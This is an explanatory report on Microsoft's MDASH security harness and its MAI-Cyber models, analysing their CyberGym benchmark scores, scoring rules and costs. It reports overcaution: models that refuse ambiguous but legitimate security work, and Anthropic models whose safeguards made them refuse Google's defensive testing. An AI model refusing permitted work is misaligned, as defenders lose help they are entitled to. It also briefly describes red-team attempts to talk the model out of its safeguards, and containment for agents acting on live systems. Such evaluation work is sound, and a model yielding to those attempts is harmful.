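| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |

The entries below MDASH are all single models, though each also needed software to give it tools. Anthropic let Mythos try each task once, but Microsoft didn't state in its announcement how many attempts MDASH had or what the run cost. A system with over 100 agents may well use far more tokens per task than a single model, so the table doesn't show which option gives the best results for the same money.

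### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Microsoft concluded from these results that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input." It argued that a single model looking at a single function can't find flaws that depend on several files, whereas a harness can organise the comparisons, debates and tests that reveal them. It also argued that the harness lasts longer than the model, because when a better model comes out, a customer can change a setting, compare the new model with the old one and keep all the plugins and other project-specific work. Microsoft had an interest in this argument, since in May it had a harness to offer but no security model of its own.

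The May scores support part of the claim. MDASH used only generally available models, yet it beat the restricted Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* later reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Mythos 5, the next specialised models, both below MDASH's May score. A good harness therefore helped at least as much as access to the best single model of the time.

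Better models have made a larger difference over a longer period, though. The top CyberGym score rose from 22.0% in the original tests to 83.1% for Mythos Preview in less than a year. Some of this gain probably came from better harnesses, but Anthropic's own results rose from 67% with Opus 4.6 to 83% with Mythos Preview. That 16-point gain is about three times MDASH's lead over Mythos Preview. Microsoft has not shown what MDASH would score with 2025 models, and it seems unlikely that any harness could have brought them close to 88%.

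In June, Microsoft ran a better test of its argument by rebuilding the MDASH pipeline while keeping the same models. It reported a new score of 96.5%, and failed tasks fell by 70%, from 174 to 52. Most of the improvement came from the preparation and scanning stages, where MDASH had become better at deciding which code to examine and which agents to use.

The two scores may not be comparable, however. Microsoft labelled the June result "any crash", meaning it also counted inputs that triggered a flaw other than the intended one. This is less strict than CyberGym's own rule, and Microsoft didn't use the label for the May score, so part of the eight-point gain may come from looser scoring.

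Microsoft then gave newer models the 52 tasks that the rebuilt system had failed. With newer OpenAI models searching for the flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 building the proofs, MDASH solved 19. It solved 21 when GPT-5.5 built the proofs and 23 when GPT-5.5-Cyber did. In one task, the older models had described only a vague risk, which the debaters rejected. GPT-5.5 identified the exact sequence of steps that caused the error, so the debaters could check it.

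Newer models thus solved up to 44% of the tasks that the old models had failed even with a better harness. This figure probably overstates their advantage, because Microsoft reran only the failures. The old models might also have solved a few on a second attempt, and the new ones might have failed some tasks that the old ones had solved. In June, Microsoft concluded more moderately than in May that the system and the models "improve in complementary ways", which fits the evidence much better.

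The tests also support the claim that the harness outlasts the model, at least over a few weeks, because Microsoft swapped in new models without redesigning the system around them. But it had just rebuilt the whole pipeline, less than three weeks after announcing it, so the harness was changing too. The parts most likely to last are the plugins and the connections to a customer's other tools.

*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security-tool developer depthfirst, argues that the difference between scoring 90% and 95% on CyberGym may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real ability. Some of the remaining failures come from vague descriptions or faults in the test setup. Microsoft found similar problems in May, when MDASH sometimes produced an input that should have worked but was in the wrong format for the test. The same caution applies to the 95.95% score that Axios reported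 in July for MDASH with Microsoft's first security model.

### Who could use MDASH

In May, Microsoft's security engineers used MDASH, and a small group of customers tested it in a private preview. Other organisations could apply through a form. By mid-June, Microsoft's engineering teams were using the system on Windows, the Azure cloud platform and the company's identity systems, alongside their existing security reviews.

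On 2 June Microsoft opened an expanded preview to "eligible organizations" and told interested customers to contact their account representative. It didn't publish the eligibility criteria. Customers could restrict who saw the findings.

Microsoft's *MDASH Engaged Partners* names the consulting firms Accenture and PwC and the technology company Insight as participants in the preview. Their comments were positive but included no results. Accenture called the early signs compelling "while still emerging", and PwC based its opinion on "early discussions and exposure to the innovation". At this stage, the detailed evidence about MDASH came from the benchmark and from Microsoft's use of the system on its own code.

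## July to October 2026: MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and its 1.1 update

In early summer 2026, the best version of MDASH that Microsoft offered to customers ran on three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. On 27 July, Microsoft released its own security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, to take over most of their work, and advertised world-class results at half the cost. The model probably made MDASH much cheaper to run, but it didn't raise the system's best benchmark score. Within three weeks, Microsoft had rewritten part of the announcement.

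### 137 billion parameters, 5 billion at a time

Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), lists 137 billion parameters in total, of which 5 billion are active for each token. A conventional model uses all its parameters, the numbers set during training, to process every token. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them to process each token.

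The model therefore uses about 3.6% of its parameters on any one token. As a rule of thumb, a model does two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so this one does about 10 billion, compared with 274 billion for a conventional model of the same total size.

The hardware still has to hold all 137 billion parameters in memory, because the router might pick any expert for the next token. At one byte each, that is 137 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop has. The design makes most sense in a data centre that processes many requests at once, which is how MDASH works. The card also describes MAI-Cyber-1-Flash as a "5B parameter model", but this figure is a better guide to the computation it needs than to its size.

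The name "expert" is a little misleading. The networks specialise during training, without anyone assigning them subjects such as C code or encryption, and their specialities often don't match any subject a person would recognise.

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has a context window of 256,000 tokens, or about 25,000 lines of code. Both the window and the total size match those Microsoft AI lists for the programming model MAI-Code-1-Flash, since this kind of fine-tuning changes the parameters' values but not their number. *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes how Microsoft also turned MAI-Code-1-Flash into a specialist for spreadsheets. The security model is thus one of several products in a line that began with the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1.

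### What Microsoft trained it on

According to Microsoft AI's data summary, the training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some from as late as May 2026. The general material includes web pages gathered by Microsoft's Bingbot crawler, public GitHub repositories, Wikipedia and licensed text. For MAI-Code-1-Flash, Microsoft raised the share of code and of records of how programmers had changed it. For the security model, it added tasks in preparing code for testing, scanning and patching it, and writing proofs of concept (inputs or short programs that demonstrate a flaw). AI models generated some of these tasks.

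Microsoft then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model practised on software it could run. Vulnerability work suits this method because a computer can check many of the results, as it does in MDASH's proof stage.

Some of the other practice material came from prompts written by GitHub Copilot users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who had not opted out. Microsoft removed identifying information first, and it didn't train the model to imitate Copilot's answers to the prompts.

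Suleyman and Gallot call data Microsoft's "deepest advantage" and point to trillions of security signals a day and an unmatched record of real attacks and repairs. The data summary lists none of this, and Copilot is the only Microsoft product it names as a source of user data. Microsoft may have drawn on its security records to design the practice tasks, and it had used past CVEs to develop MDASH's agents. Still, there is little public evidence that the model itself learned from data no rival has.

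The summary also leaves unclear whether the GitHub data affected the benchmark results. The patches for CyberGym's flaws were already public, so they could easily have been in that data. Microsoft reports that it removed material overlapping with the benchmarks it had set aside for evaluation, but it doesn't name those benchmarks.

### The model on its own

According to the Microsoft card, the model is intended to find, rank and help fix vulnerabilities across millions of lines of code. Microsoft also tested it outside MDASH, in a simple harness that let it work through a command line.

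| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CRSBench | The whole process expected of an automated security system | 0.651 |
| CyberSecEval 4 | Understanding reports about attackers | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval 4 | Analysing malware | 0.33 |
| CVEBench | Exploiting real flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
| ExploitGym | Building exploits for kernels, browsers and other programs | 0 in all three |

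The zeros on ExploitGym are reassuring, since it is the closest of these tests to what an attacker would want. But they don't rule out the ability, because Microsoft tested the release version, whose training had included safety data, and it may have refused some tasks that it could have done. Even with that training, it could exploit some web applications in CVEBench. According to the card, the model might score higher inside MDASH, where it works alongside other models.

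The table has no CyberGym score because Microsoft published that result only for the whole system, so nobody outside the company can tell how many CyberGym tasks the small model would solve alone.

Microsoft trained the model to do defensive work, such as patching, and to avoid offensive work, such as deploying malware. It also trained the model to forget material that could help with harm unrelated to computer security, including weapons development. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, then ran a four-part assessment:

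- The team measured the model's ability to write malware, find flaws in critical infrastructure, develop complete exploits and carry out long tasks.
- An automated system tried to talk the model out of its safeguards, drawing on more than a million such conversations.
- Security experts tested the model by hand in realistic work. Among other things, they checked whether several outputs could add up to something more dangerous.
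- An independent third party made its own assessment and reported no critical findings.

The tests were broad, but Microsoft published few of the results. The card omits the share of automated attacks that succeeded and the name of the third party, and "no critical findings" doesn't rule out serious findings one grade lower.

Microsoft deliberately made the first version cautious. The model may refuse an ambiguous request even when the person has a legitimate reason, and the company planned to adjust this with experience. Too much caution can make a security model useless to defenders. For example, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a Google test on new changes to Chrome's code. Google had to leave out Anthropic's models released after Claude Opus 4.6 because their safeguards made them refuse the work.

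### Which model gets which task

MDASH routes tasks between whole models, in addition to the mixture-of-experts routing inside a single model. Suleyman and Gallot say the small model handles up to 90% of tasks and GPT-5.4 handles the rest. David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI security, told Axios that the small model does roughly 95% of the work. According to the model card, Microsoft replaced 80% of the existing models in MDASH. These figures may differ because they count different things (tasks, work and models), and Microsoft hasn't defined any of them precisely.

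To see why routing saves money, suppose a scan has 100 tasks, and each costs $1 on the large model or $0.10 on the small one (these prices are invented).

| Tasks for the small model | Cost of the small model | Cost of the large model | Total | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $100 | $100 | $1.00 |
| 90 | $9 | $10 | $19 | $0.19 |
| 95 | $9.50 | $5 | $14.50 | $0.145 |

Even when 90 tasks run on the small model, the ten on the large one account for more than half of the bill. Using Weston's 95% instead of Microsoft's 90% would therefore cut the total by almost a quarter.

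This example saves over 80%, while Microsoft reported about 50%. Real routing saves less for several reasons. Hard tasks usually take more tokens. If the ten hardest cost $4 each on the large model, a scan would cost $130 using only that model and $49 with routing, a saving of 62%. The small model also makes mistakes. If it fails at ten of its 90 tasks and the large model redoes them, the routed scan costs $59 and the saving drops to 55%. Finally, MDASH already used GPT-5.4 mini before July, so it had less to save than a system that ran everything on its largest model.

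Routing also depends on recognising which tasks are hard. A harness can assign tasks in advance, for instance by giving one stage to the small model and another to the large one, or it can run the small model first and pass on the failures. The second method works well when MDASH tries to prove a flaw, because a failed proof is easy to detect. It works less well for scanning, because if the small model misses a flaw in a file, the harness gets no signal to send that file to GPT-5.4. Microsoft's announcement doesn't explain how MDASH assigns tasks to models.

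The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* pointed out that the arrangement also keeps Microsoft dependent on OpenAI, whose model still does the most difficult work.

Google had reached a similar design a week earlier. Its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is also a small model fine-tuned for security, and it runs inside CodeMender, Google's system for finding and fixing flaws. Popa and Flynn argue that a cheap model is better suited to large programs because the system can call it many times to follow more paths through the code. They tested this on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Given the same number of calls, the new model found 55 confirmed issues, the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The other two models missed ten of the 55. The test suggests that specialised training helps, and that a small model can find flaws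 that a larger one misses. It doesn't show that a small specialist beats the best large model, because Opus 4.6 was no longer among the strongest models by then.

### Half the cost of what?

Suleyman and Gallot open their announcement by claiming that MDASH and the new model deliver "world-class performance at 50% of the cost of leading models". Further down, they specify that the 50% saving is relative to Microsoft's best existing MDASH setup, which uses three OpenAI models. Microsoft's other announcement that day likewise gives a saving of almost 50% "vs. the current MDASH configuration in market today". Most readers would instead take the opening claim to mean that the system costs half as much as Mythos or Google's model.

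The saving is therefore relative to the earlier MDASH. The broader wording is defensible only because the earlier setup consisted of leading OpenAI models. Neither post compares costs with Anthropic's or Google's systems or gives a dollar amount.

News reports also differed on what the cost was compared with. Quartz (2026) correctly reported it as half that of the current MDASH configuration. CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026), a Chinese trade report, wrote that the system cost about half as much as other leading commercial models. ITPro's *It delivers world-class performance at 50 percent of the cost* used the broader claim in its headline and quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promising "frontier-grade security at half the cost". Microsoft's product page for the model still compares its cost with that of leading models.

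### How Microsoft compared itself with rivals

At the launch, Microsoft showed a chart of CyberGym scores with its own system well ahead. CBINEWS gives the figures.

| System | Score in the chart | How it ran |
|---|---|---|
| MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 95.95% | Two models in a harness with more than 100 agents |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | A single model |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | A single model, set-up not described |
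| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | A single model, set-up not described |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 83.2% | A single model in CodeMender, with up to five calls per task |

Google's entry is the most similar to Microsoft's. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* explains that several CodeMender agents, all using the same small model, worked together to produce one combined report, and only that final report counted.

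OpenAI presented GPT-5.5-Cyber as the most capable single model for finding and patching flaws, according to The Decoder. Build Fast with AI's *GPT-5.5-Cyber Review* (2026) also describes the 85.6% as a single-model result, the highest on CyberGym at the time. Microsoft's post doesn't describe the harness or the number of attempts behind the scores for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The chart therefore compares OpenAI models that ran without MDASH to a system that contains another OpenAI model, so it can't show how the models themselves rank.

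### What counts as solving a task

A more serious problem with the chart was that Microsoft had scored its own system under the lenient any-crash rule, as it had in June. The company later published results under three rules, which the program with five names can illustrate. Suppose the benchmark task is to find an input that exploits the missing check on the number, but the program also crashes if someone enters an empty name.

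| Rule | What counts as a success | Microsoft's score | Tasks out of 1,507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | Any input that crashes the program, so the empty name would do | 95.95% | 1,446 |
| Target, any of several | At least one of the submitted inputs triggers the right flaw, such as a request for number nine | 90.4% | About 1,362 |
| Final submission | The system picks a single input, and it triggers the right flaw | 86.3% | About 1,300 |

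The any-crash rule has some value, because an empty name that crashes the program reveals a real bug, perhaps one nobody knew about. In May, however, CyberGym's public leaderboard ranked systems by the share of target flaws they reproduced, and a system could count a task as solved if any of its attempts succeeded. CyberGym introduced the stricter final-submission rule in July.

Microsoft corrected its two announcements separately. An editor's note at the top of the Microsoft company blog post now mentions additional details on the model's "crash score". The text labels the 96% an any-crash score and defines the term in a footnote. The number is unchanged, but readers can now see that it measures something different from the leaderboard.

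Suleyman and Gallot made larger changes to their post. The 27 July version put the 96% next to a claim of "+12 pt above Mythos", which Quartz and The Decoder repeated. In the 13 August version, they replaced that claim with statements that 96% was the any-crash score and that the system outperformed Mythos on the CyberGym leaderboard. At the end of the post, they added the scores under the other two rules. The date at the top also changed to 13 August, so a new reader could think Microsoft announced the model that day.

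The August version kept the chart, which compares Microsoft's any-crash score with rivals' scores of 83.2% to 85.6%. The rivals' scores were most likely target scores, because that was the benchmark's standard measure. If so, Microsoft's lead over Mythos 5 was 6.6 points under the target rule and 2.5 points under the final-submission rule. Its lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber, the best rival in the chart, shrank from ten points to about five under the target rule and 0.7, or about ten tasks, under the final-submission rule. Depthfirst's warning about small differences near the top of CyberGym applies to the 0.7-point lead. That figure may also slightly understate Microsoft's lead, because Microsoft says it filtered out doubtful cases that the benchmark might have accepted.

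### Did the new model improve MDASH?

The Microsoft model card overstates how much MAI-Cyber-1-Flash improved MDASH's CyberGym score. It attributes a rise from 88.4% to 95.95% to replacing 80% of the system's models with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, but the first figure is from May, before Microsoft rebuilt the MDASH pipeline. In June, the rebuilt system scored 96.5% without MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, also under the any-crash rule. The July system, which used the new model, solved nine fewer tasks.

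The May score probably followed the target rule, since it went on the public leaderboard. If so, the fair comparison is 88.45% in May against 90.4% in July, a gain of about two points that includes any effect of the June rebuild.

Nine tasks out of 1,507 is a small loss, and customers would probably accept it to save nearly half the cost. It is a good result for a model that uses 5 billion parameters at a time to match three OpenAI models with only occasional help from GPT-5.4. Microsoft's product page, which claims "comparable performance" at a lower cost, describes the result more accurately than the model card does.

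### A private preview and a confusion over dates

Microsoft distributed the model through a private preview in Azure AI Foundry, its cloud platform for AI models, and reviewed and approved each customer. The model could be used only within MDASH, so anyone who wanted to try it had to sign up for MDASH.

Several news outlets nevertheless reported a public preview. ITPro gave the date as 3 August, and Axios said it would begin the following week, which agrees with ITPro's date. The Paypers, a payments trade publication, gave 3 November.

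The public preview that Microsoft's July post announces for 3 August is of Project Perception, a different product presented at the same event. ITPro and Axios apparently applied that date to the model. The November date doesn't match anything in Microsoft's post and is probably an error.

Project Perception is a system of AI agents for general security work. Its "red" agents look for ways into an organisation's systems, "blue" agents judge which of these pose a real risk, and "green" agents fix the problems. MDASH supplies it with information about software flaws. Microsoft planned to use MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in Perception later, so customers who joined the public preview in August didn't get the model through Perception. Weston told Axios that Microsoft still had to "earn the right" to let such agents act more independently.

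### MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash

Microsoft released an update, MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash, on 27 October, three months after the first model. Little about it is public. TrustList, comparing it with MAI Cyber 2 Flash, puts its context window at about 250,000 tokens, so Microsoft seems to have left the window unchanged from the first model.

Microsoft AI said in its July data summary that the first model would not keep learning while customers used it, but that Microsoft might fine-tune it further and release the results as later versions. The number 1.1 suggests that this update was one of those versions. It isn't clear whether Microsoft also made the model less cautious, as it said in July it might.

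If the December rollout keeps to schedule, version 1.1 will have been in use for about seven weeks when MAI Cyber 2 Flash begins to replace it.

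## November 2026: what Microsoft announced about MAI Cyber 2 Flash

MAI Cyber 2 Flash was one of seven models that Microsoft announced on 17 November 2026, the first day of Ignite. Two of the others write program code, two work with images and one holds spoken conversations. The last, Decision 1.1, helps companies' applications choose which model to use for a task. Microsoft AI presented the models as cheap enough to run agents "24-7" at a time when customers' spending on tokens was rising fast. In its overview, it described MAI Cyber 2 Flash in one sentence, claiming that the model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark at a tiny fraction of the cost.

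### Finding flaws, recommending fixes and investigating threats

According to TrustList, Microsoft intends the model to find vulnerabilities, recommend fixes and investigate threats. The first two continue the work of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

Investigating threats is different from the four main uses listed in Microsoft AI's card for the first model, which all concern finding, ranking and fixing flaws in code. A threat investigation usually starts from something suspicious on a running system, such as a company's server sending a large file to an unknown address at three in the morning. An investigator would check who was logged in, which program sent the file and whether other machines had done the same. Much of the evidence is in activity records, and there may be no software flaw if the attacker used a stolen password.

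Microsoft had tested its first model on skills related to investigating threats. The results were middling for understanding reports about attackers and poor for analysing malware. The scores TrustList gives for the new model come from tests of finding vulnerabilities and, judging by one benchmark's name, exploiting them. There is therefore less evidence that the new model can investigate threats than that it can find flaws.

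The new task would suit Perception, Microsoft's system of agents for general security work, whose "blue" agents judge which risks are real. In July, Microsoft planned to eventually use its first security model in Perception. On the day of the November announcement, Holeček (2026) presented updates to Perception in *Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception*.

### What the model learned from

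TrustList reports that Microsoft built the model on its own security data. Suleyman and Gallot said much the same about the first model in July. TrustList doesn't specify which data Microsoft used, so the claim is as hard to check as it was in July.

Microsoft left 92 of the 905 tasks out of its main benchmark result because they overlapped with the model's training data. That data must therefore include material related to some of the benchmark's vulnerabilities, perhaps the code, the patches or public reports.

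Microsoft also built on its earlier security models, according to Europa Press. It may have continued training the existing model, in which case the new one would probably still have 137 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active. The longer context window doesn't rule this out, since developers can extend a window by training a model on longer texts.

Alternatively, Microsoft may have started from a newer model and reused the practice tasks it had prepared for the older ones. MAI Code 2 Flash, announced the same day, would be an obvious candidate because Microsoft AI based the first security model on MAI-Code-1-Flash, the programming model of that generation. This is only a guess, since Europa Press doesn't connect the two new models.

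Neither Europa Press nor TrustList gives a parameter count. Output tokens cost 86% less than with version 1.1, which is weak evidence that the new model is smaller, but Microsoft could also have improved its hardware or accepted a smaller profit.

The two accounts also contain no safety evaluations. Microsoft's tests of the first model, including those on ExploitGym, where it scored zero, apply only to that model. A successor that is better at finding flaws may also be better at exploiting them, so Microsoft would need to repeat the tests on the new model.

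### What a million tokens can hold

The context window grew from about 250,000 tokens in version 1.1 to one million, or from about 25,000 lines of code to about 100,000. According to TrustList, this lets the model take in more of a codebase during multi-step investigations.

The difference in space for code is probably larger than four to one, because the window also has to hold the model's instructions, tool results and reasoning. If these take up 100,000 tokens, version 1.1 has 150,000 left for code and the new model has 900,000, or six times as much.

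A flaw spread over three short files fits easily into either context window, but an agent usually has to find those files first. Suppose it opens 40 files of 1,000 lines each, about 400,000 tokens in total, while tracing where the number in the five-name program comes from. With version 1.1, the harness would have to remove some of the earlier files or replace them with summaries. A summary is unlikely to mention a missing check, so the agent could lose the detail that makes the number dangerous before it reaches the file that passes the number in. The new model can keep all 40 files in its context window.

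Large programs still don't fit in the window. The table shows what would happen if someone split a one-million-line program into window-sized parts and assigned files to them at random.

| | MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash | MAI Cyber 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per window | About 25,000 | About 100,000 |
| Parts needed for one million lines | 40 | 10 |
| Chance that two particular files share a part | 2.5% | 10% |
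| Chance that three particular files share a part | 0.06% | 1% |

The larger window improves the odds considerably, but 1% is still too low to be useful for finding flaws that span three files. This is why MDASH indexes a program before scanning it and lets agents look up related code. Good selection matters more than window size, although selection mistakes do less harm with a larger window because the harness can include files that are only possibly relevant.

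Filling the context window has disadvantages too. An agent normally processes the accumulated text again at each step, so 20 steps with 400,000 tokens in the window use eight million input tokens. A model can also overlook a detail in a very long text that it would notice in a short one. For a simple flaw in a single file, the extra space helps little.

### Agents that protect live systems

Microsoft intends the model for more than scanning source code. Europa Press, paraphrasing the company's announcement, reports that it is meant to meet security, alignment and containment needs when customers develop monitoring and control agents. These agents would protect and update production systems continuously and in real time, at a much lower cost.

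A production system is one that people are using, such as a shop's live website, rather than a test copy. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Containment limits what the AI can reach or change if alignment fails, for example by denying it access to customer records.

The emphasis on cost makes sense because a monitoring agent runs continuously, while a company might scan its source code only once a week. If an agent checks one system every minute and uses 5,000 tokens each time (an invented figure), it uses 7.2 million tokens a day. A company with 100 such systems would use 720 million. At that volume, even a very good model is impractical if each token is expensive.

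Updating live systems is also riskier than reporting flaws. An engineer loses some time if MDASH reports a flaw that doesn't exist, but customers may be unable to pay if an agent installs a faulty fix on the shop's website. An agent that can change the website could also do serious damage if it misunderstood its instructions or an attacker manipulated it, so containment has to cover the defending agent too.

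Europa Press relays a statement of purpose without test results. It is unclear from the statement whether the model has new safeguards or whether Microsoft expects the surrounding software to provide them. A cheaper model makes constant monitoring affordable, but it doesn't determine how much an agent should be allowed to change without a person's approval.

### The three versions and their place in MDASH

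Microsoft has now announced three versions of its security model in less than four months.

| | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash | MAI Cyber 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Released 27 July 2026 | Released 27 October 2026 | Announced 17 November 2026 |
| Context window | 256,000 tokens | About 250,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
| Base model | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Probably MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Builds on earlier MAI Cyber models, exact base unclear |
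| Role in MDASH | Handles up to 90% of tasks | The MAI model due for replacement in December | Replaces the existing MAI model, share of tasks unclear |

It isn't clear whether MDASH will still pass hard tasks to a larger model. With the first version, Microsoft reserved the largest models, in practice OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for exceptionally hard tasks. TrustList reports only that MAI Cyber 2 Flash will replace the existing model in MDASH's "MAI profile", presumably one of several sets of models customers can choose from, so the rest of the arrangement may well stay the same.

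If the benchmark claim is right and the small MAI Cyber 2 Flash matches GPT-6 Astra, there is little reason to keep treating GPT-5.4, which is much older than Astra, as the expert for the hardest cases. Microsoft would have to bring in a newer large model or rely on its own model for more of the work.

A second model can be useful even if it is slightly weaker overall, because the two may fail at different tasks. Suppose the small model fails at eight tasks out of 100 and the large one fails at nine, but only four tasks defeat both. If MDASH passes the small model's eight failures to the large one, only four remain unsolved. MDASH's debates also require a second model. Dropping OpenAI's models entirely would save money and reduce Microsoft's dependence on a rival, but it would probably make MDASH less accurate.

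Microsoft also announced Decision 1.1 at Ignite. Europa Press describes it as a way to build routing into applications, so that they call larger and more expensive models only when necessary. MDASH already does this, but Europa Press presents Decision 1.1 as a product for companies' own applications and doesn't mention MDASH.

### A customer's test

Microsoft also announced that one customer, in its own evaluations, found 20% better token efficiency than with several older rival models. TrustList reports the result but doesn't name the customer, the rival models, or the version of Microsoft's model that the customer tested.

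Token efficiency describes how much text a model needs to process or produce to do a job. The 20% figure could mean that a job that used to take 100,000 tokens now takes 80,000, or that the model does 20% more work with the same number of tokens, so the job would take about 83,000. Either reduction would be useful on a large scan, and the model would also finish sooner if most of the reduction came from its output.

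A number is more informative than the general praise from Microsoft's partners during the preview, but it is hard to judge how independent the test was without the customer's name. Efficiency also means little without a measure of quality, because a model can save tokens by giving up early or checking fewer files. TrustList doesn't report how many real flaws the models found in the customer's evaluations or how many false alarms they raised. Because the rivals were older models, the result also doesn't show how MAI Cyber 2 Flash compares with the models customers could choose in November.

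## The benchmark results and costs behind the November announcement

Microsoft AI claims that its new security model "beats GPT-6 Astra's quality" on CyberGym-E2E and costs under 2% as much for each task. TrustList reports that Microsoft's model solved 92.3% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra, a large general model from OpenAI, solved 91.5%. These scores are too close to show which model is better. Microsoft based its cost comparison on list prices, which aren't the prices its customers pay.

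### Finding, proving and fixing a flaw

"E2E" stands for end to end. In CyberGym's standard setting, an AI system receives a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it. In CyberGym-E2E, the agent gets a program's source code and the tools to build and run it, but no description of a flaw. It has to find a flaw, produce an input that demonstrates it and write a patch. It can test its work repeatedly until it runs out of time or money.

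*CyberGym-E2E* reports a median of 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines of code per program. That is roughly six million tokens, six times what fits in MAI Cyber 2 Flash's context window. The developers' own fixes are usually small, with a median of seven changed lines in one file.

Three checks decide whether an agent has solved a task. In the program with five names, they would work like this:

1. The agent's input has to crash the original program, as a request for number nine would.
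2. The same input must no longer crash the program after the agent's patch.
3. The patched program has to pass tests written by its developers, so an agent can't succeed by deleting the list of names.

A fourth check, which doesn't affect the score, records whether the patch also stops the crash the researchers had in mind when they created the task. Old versions of real programs often contain several flaws. If the program with five names also crashes when someone enters an empty name, an agent that finds and fixes that flaw has still solved the task.

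This rule is sensible, since the other flaw is real too, but it changes what the score means. A result of 92% means that the model found and fixed at least one flaw in 92% of the tasks, not that it finds 92% of the flaws in a program. The June results for earlier models show how large the difference can be.

| Model | Patching a flaw it was shown | Whole task | Whole task, with the intended flaw fixed |
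|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes left the intended flaw in place. For the November models, TrustList gives only a "task success" rate, which is most likely the share of tasks on which a model passed the three checks. In July, Microsoft scored its own model on CyberGym under a lenient rule and listed the result beside rivals' scores that probably followed a stricter one. This time the benchmark itself is lenient, which presumably helped both models.

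The table also shows that finding a flaw is much harder than fixing it. Models that received the crash and the input that caused it patched over 80% of the flaws.

### Why the two scores are a tie

Microsoft reported results on 813 tasks. MAI Cyber 2 Flash solved about 750 of them and GPT-6 Astra about 744.

A different set of 813 similar tasks would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*:

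- MAI Cyber 2 Flash: √(0.923 × 0.077 / 813) ≈ 0.9 percentage points
- GPT-6 Astra: √(0.915 × 0.085 / 813) ≈ 1.0 percentage points

If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, nearly twice the gap of 0.7 (the published 0.8 comes from rounding). Two equally good models would differ by at least six tasks about 60% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about two points in Astra's favour to a little over three in Microsoft's.

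The real uncertainty is probably larger because the tasks aren't fully independent. In the June version of the benchmark, a quarter of them came from three programs (Ghostscript, binutils and FFmpeg). A model that handles Ghostscript well has an advantage on up to 92 tasks. An agent might even solve several tasks with one old flaw if that flaw is present in several versions of a program.

The calculation also treats the models as if they had taken separate tests, although both attempted the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise because tasks that both models solve, or both fail, don't help tell them apart. The table shows two invented patterns of results that would produce the same totals.

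| | Similar failures | Different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 63 tasks | 33 tasks |
| Only GPT-6 Astra fails | 6 tasks | 36 tasks |
| Only MAI Cyber 2 Flash fails | 0 tasks | 30 tasks |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal models | About 3% | About 54% |

Microsoft would have fair evidence of a small advantage only if the two models failed on largely the same tasks. If they failed on different tasks, customers would gain from using both models, since there would be only 33 tasks that neither would solve. Microsoft could settle this by publishing which tasks each model solved. Running each model several times would also help, because a model can solve a task once and fail it the next time.

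CyberGym-E2E is also getting too easy to separate the best models. Depthfirst recommended it as one of the replacements for the standard CyberGym test, which it described as saturated after several companies passed 90%. In June, GPT-5.4 had the top score on CyberGym-E2E, at 65.9%. By November, two models had scored above 90%, though Microsoft's test conditions may have differed from those in June.

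### Which model had half the reasoning budget?

The two models had different reasoning budgets, and it isn't certain which had less. TrustList reports 91.5% for "a larger rival model using half the reasoning budget", which most naturally means that Astra had the smaller budget. It could also mean that Microsoft's model used only half as much as its rival, which would make the result more impressive.

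Judging by Microsoft's cost claim, Astra probably had the smaller budget. Microsoft's price per token is one hundredth of Astra's, as the next part of the calculation shows. If the small model had used half as many tokens as Astra, it would have cost about 0.5% as much, and Microsoft would probably have advertised "less than 1%". A figure just under 2% fits a model that used nearly twice as many. The inference is uncertain because a budget is only a limit and much of the cost comes from reading code.

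If so, Astra might have won with an equal budget. In the June tests, raising the spending limit from $5 to $10 per task lifted GPT-5.2-Codex from 14.5% to 20.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 17.4% to 22.6%. Those limits covered all tokens, and a model that already solves over 90% of the tasks has less room to improve, but Astra needed only seven more successes to overtake, less than 1% of the total tasks.

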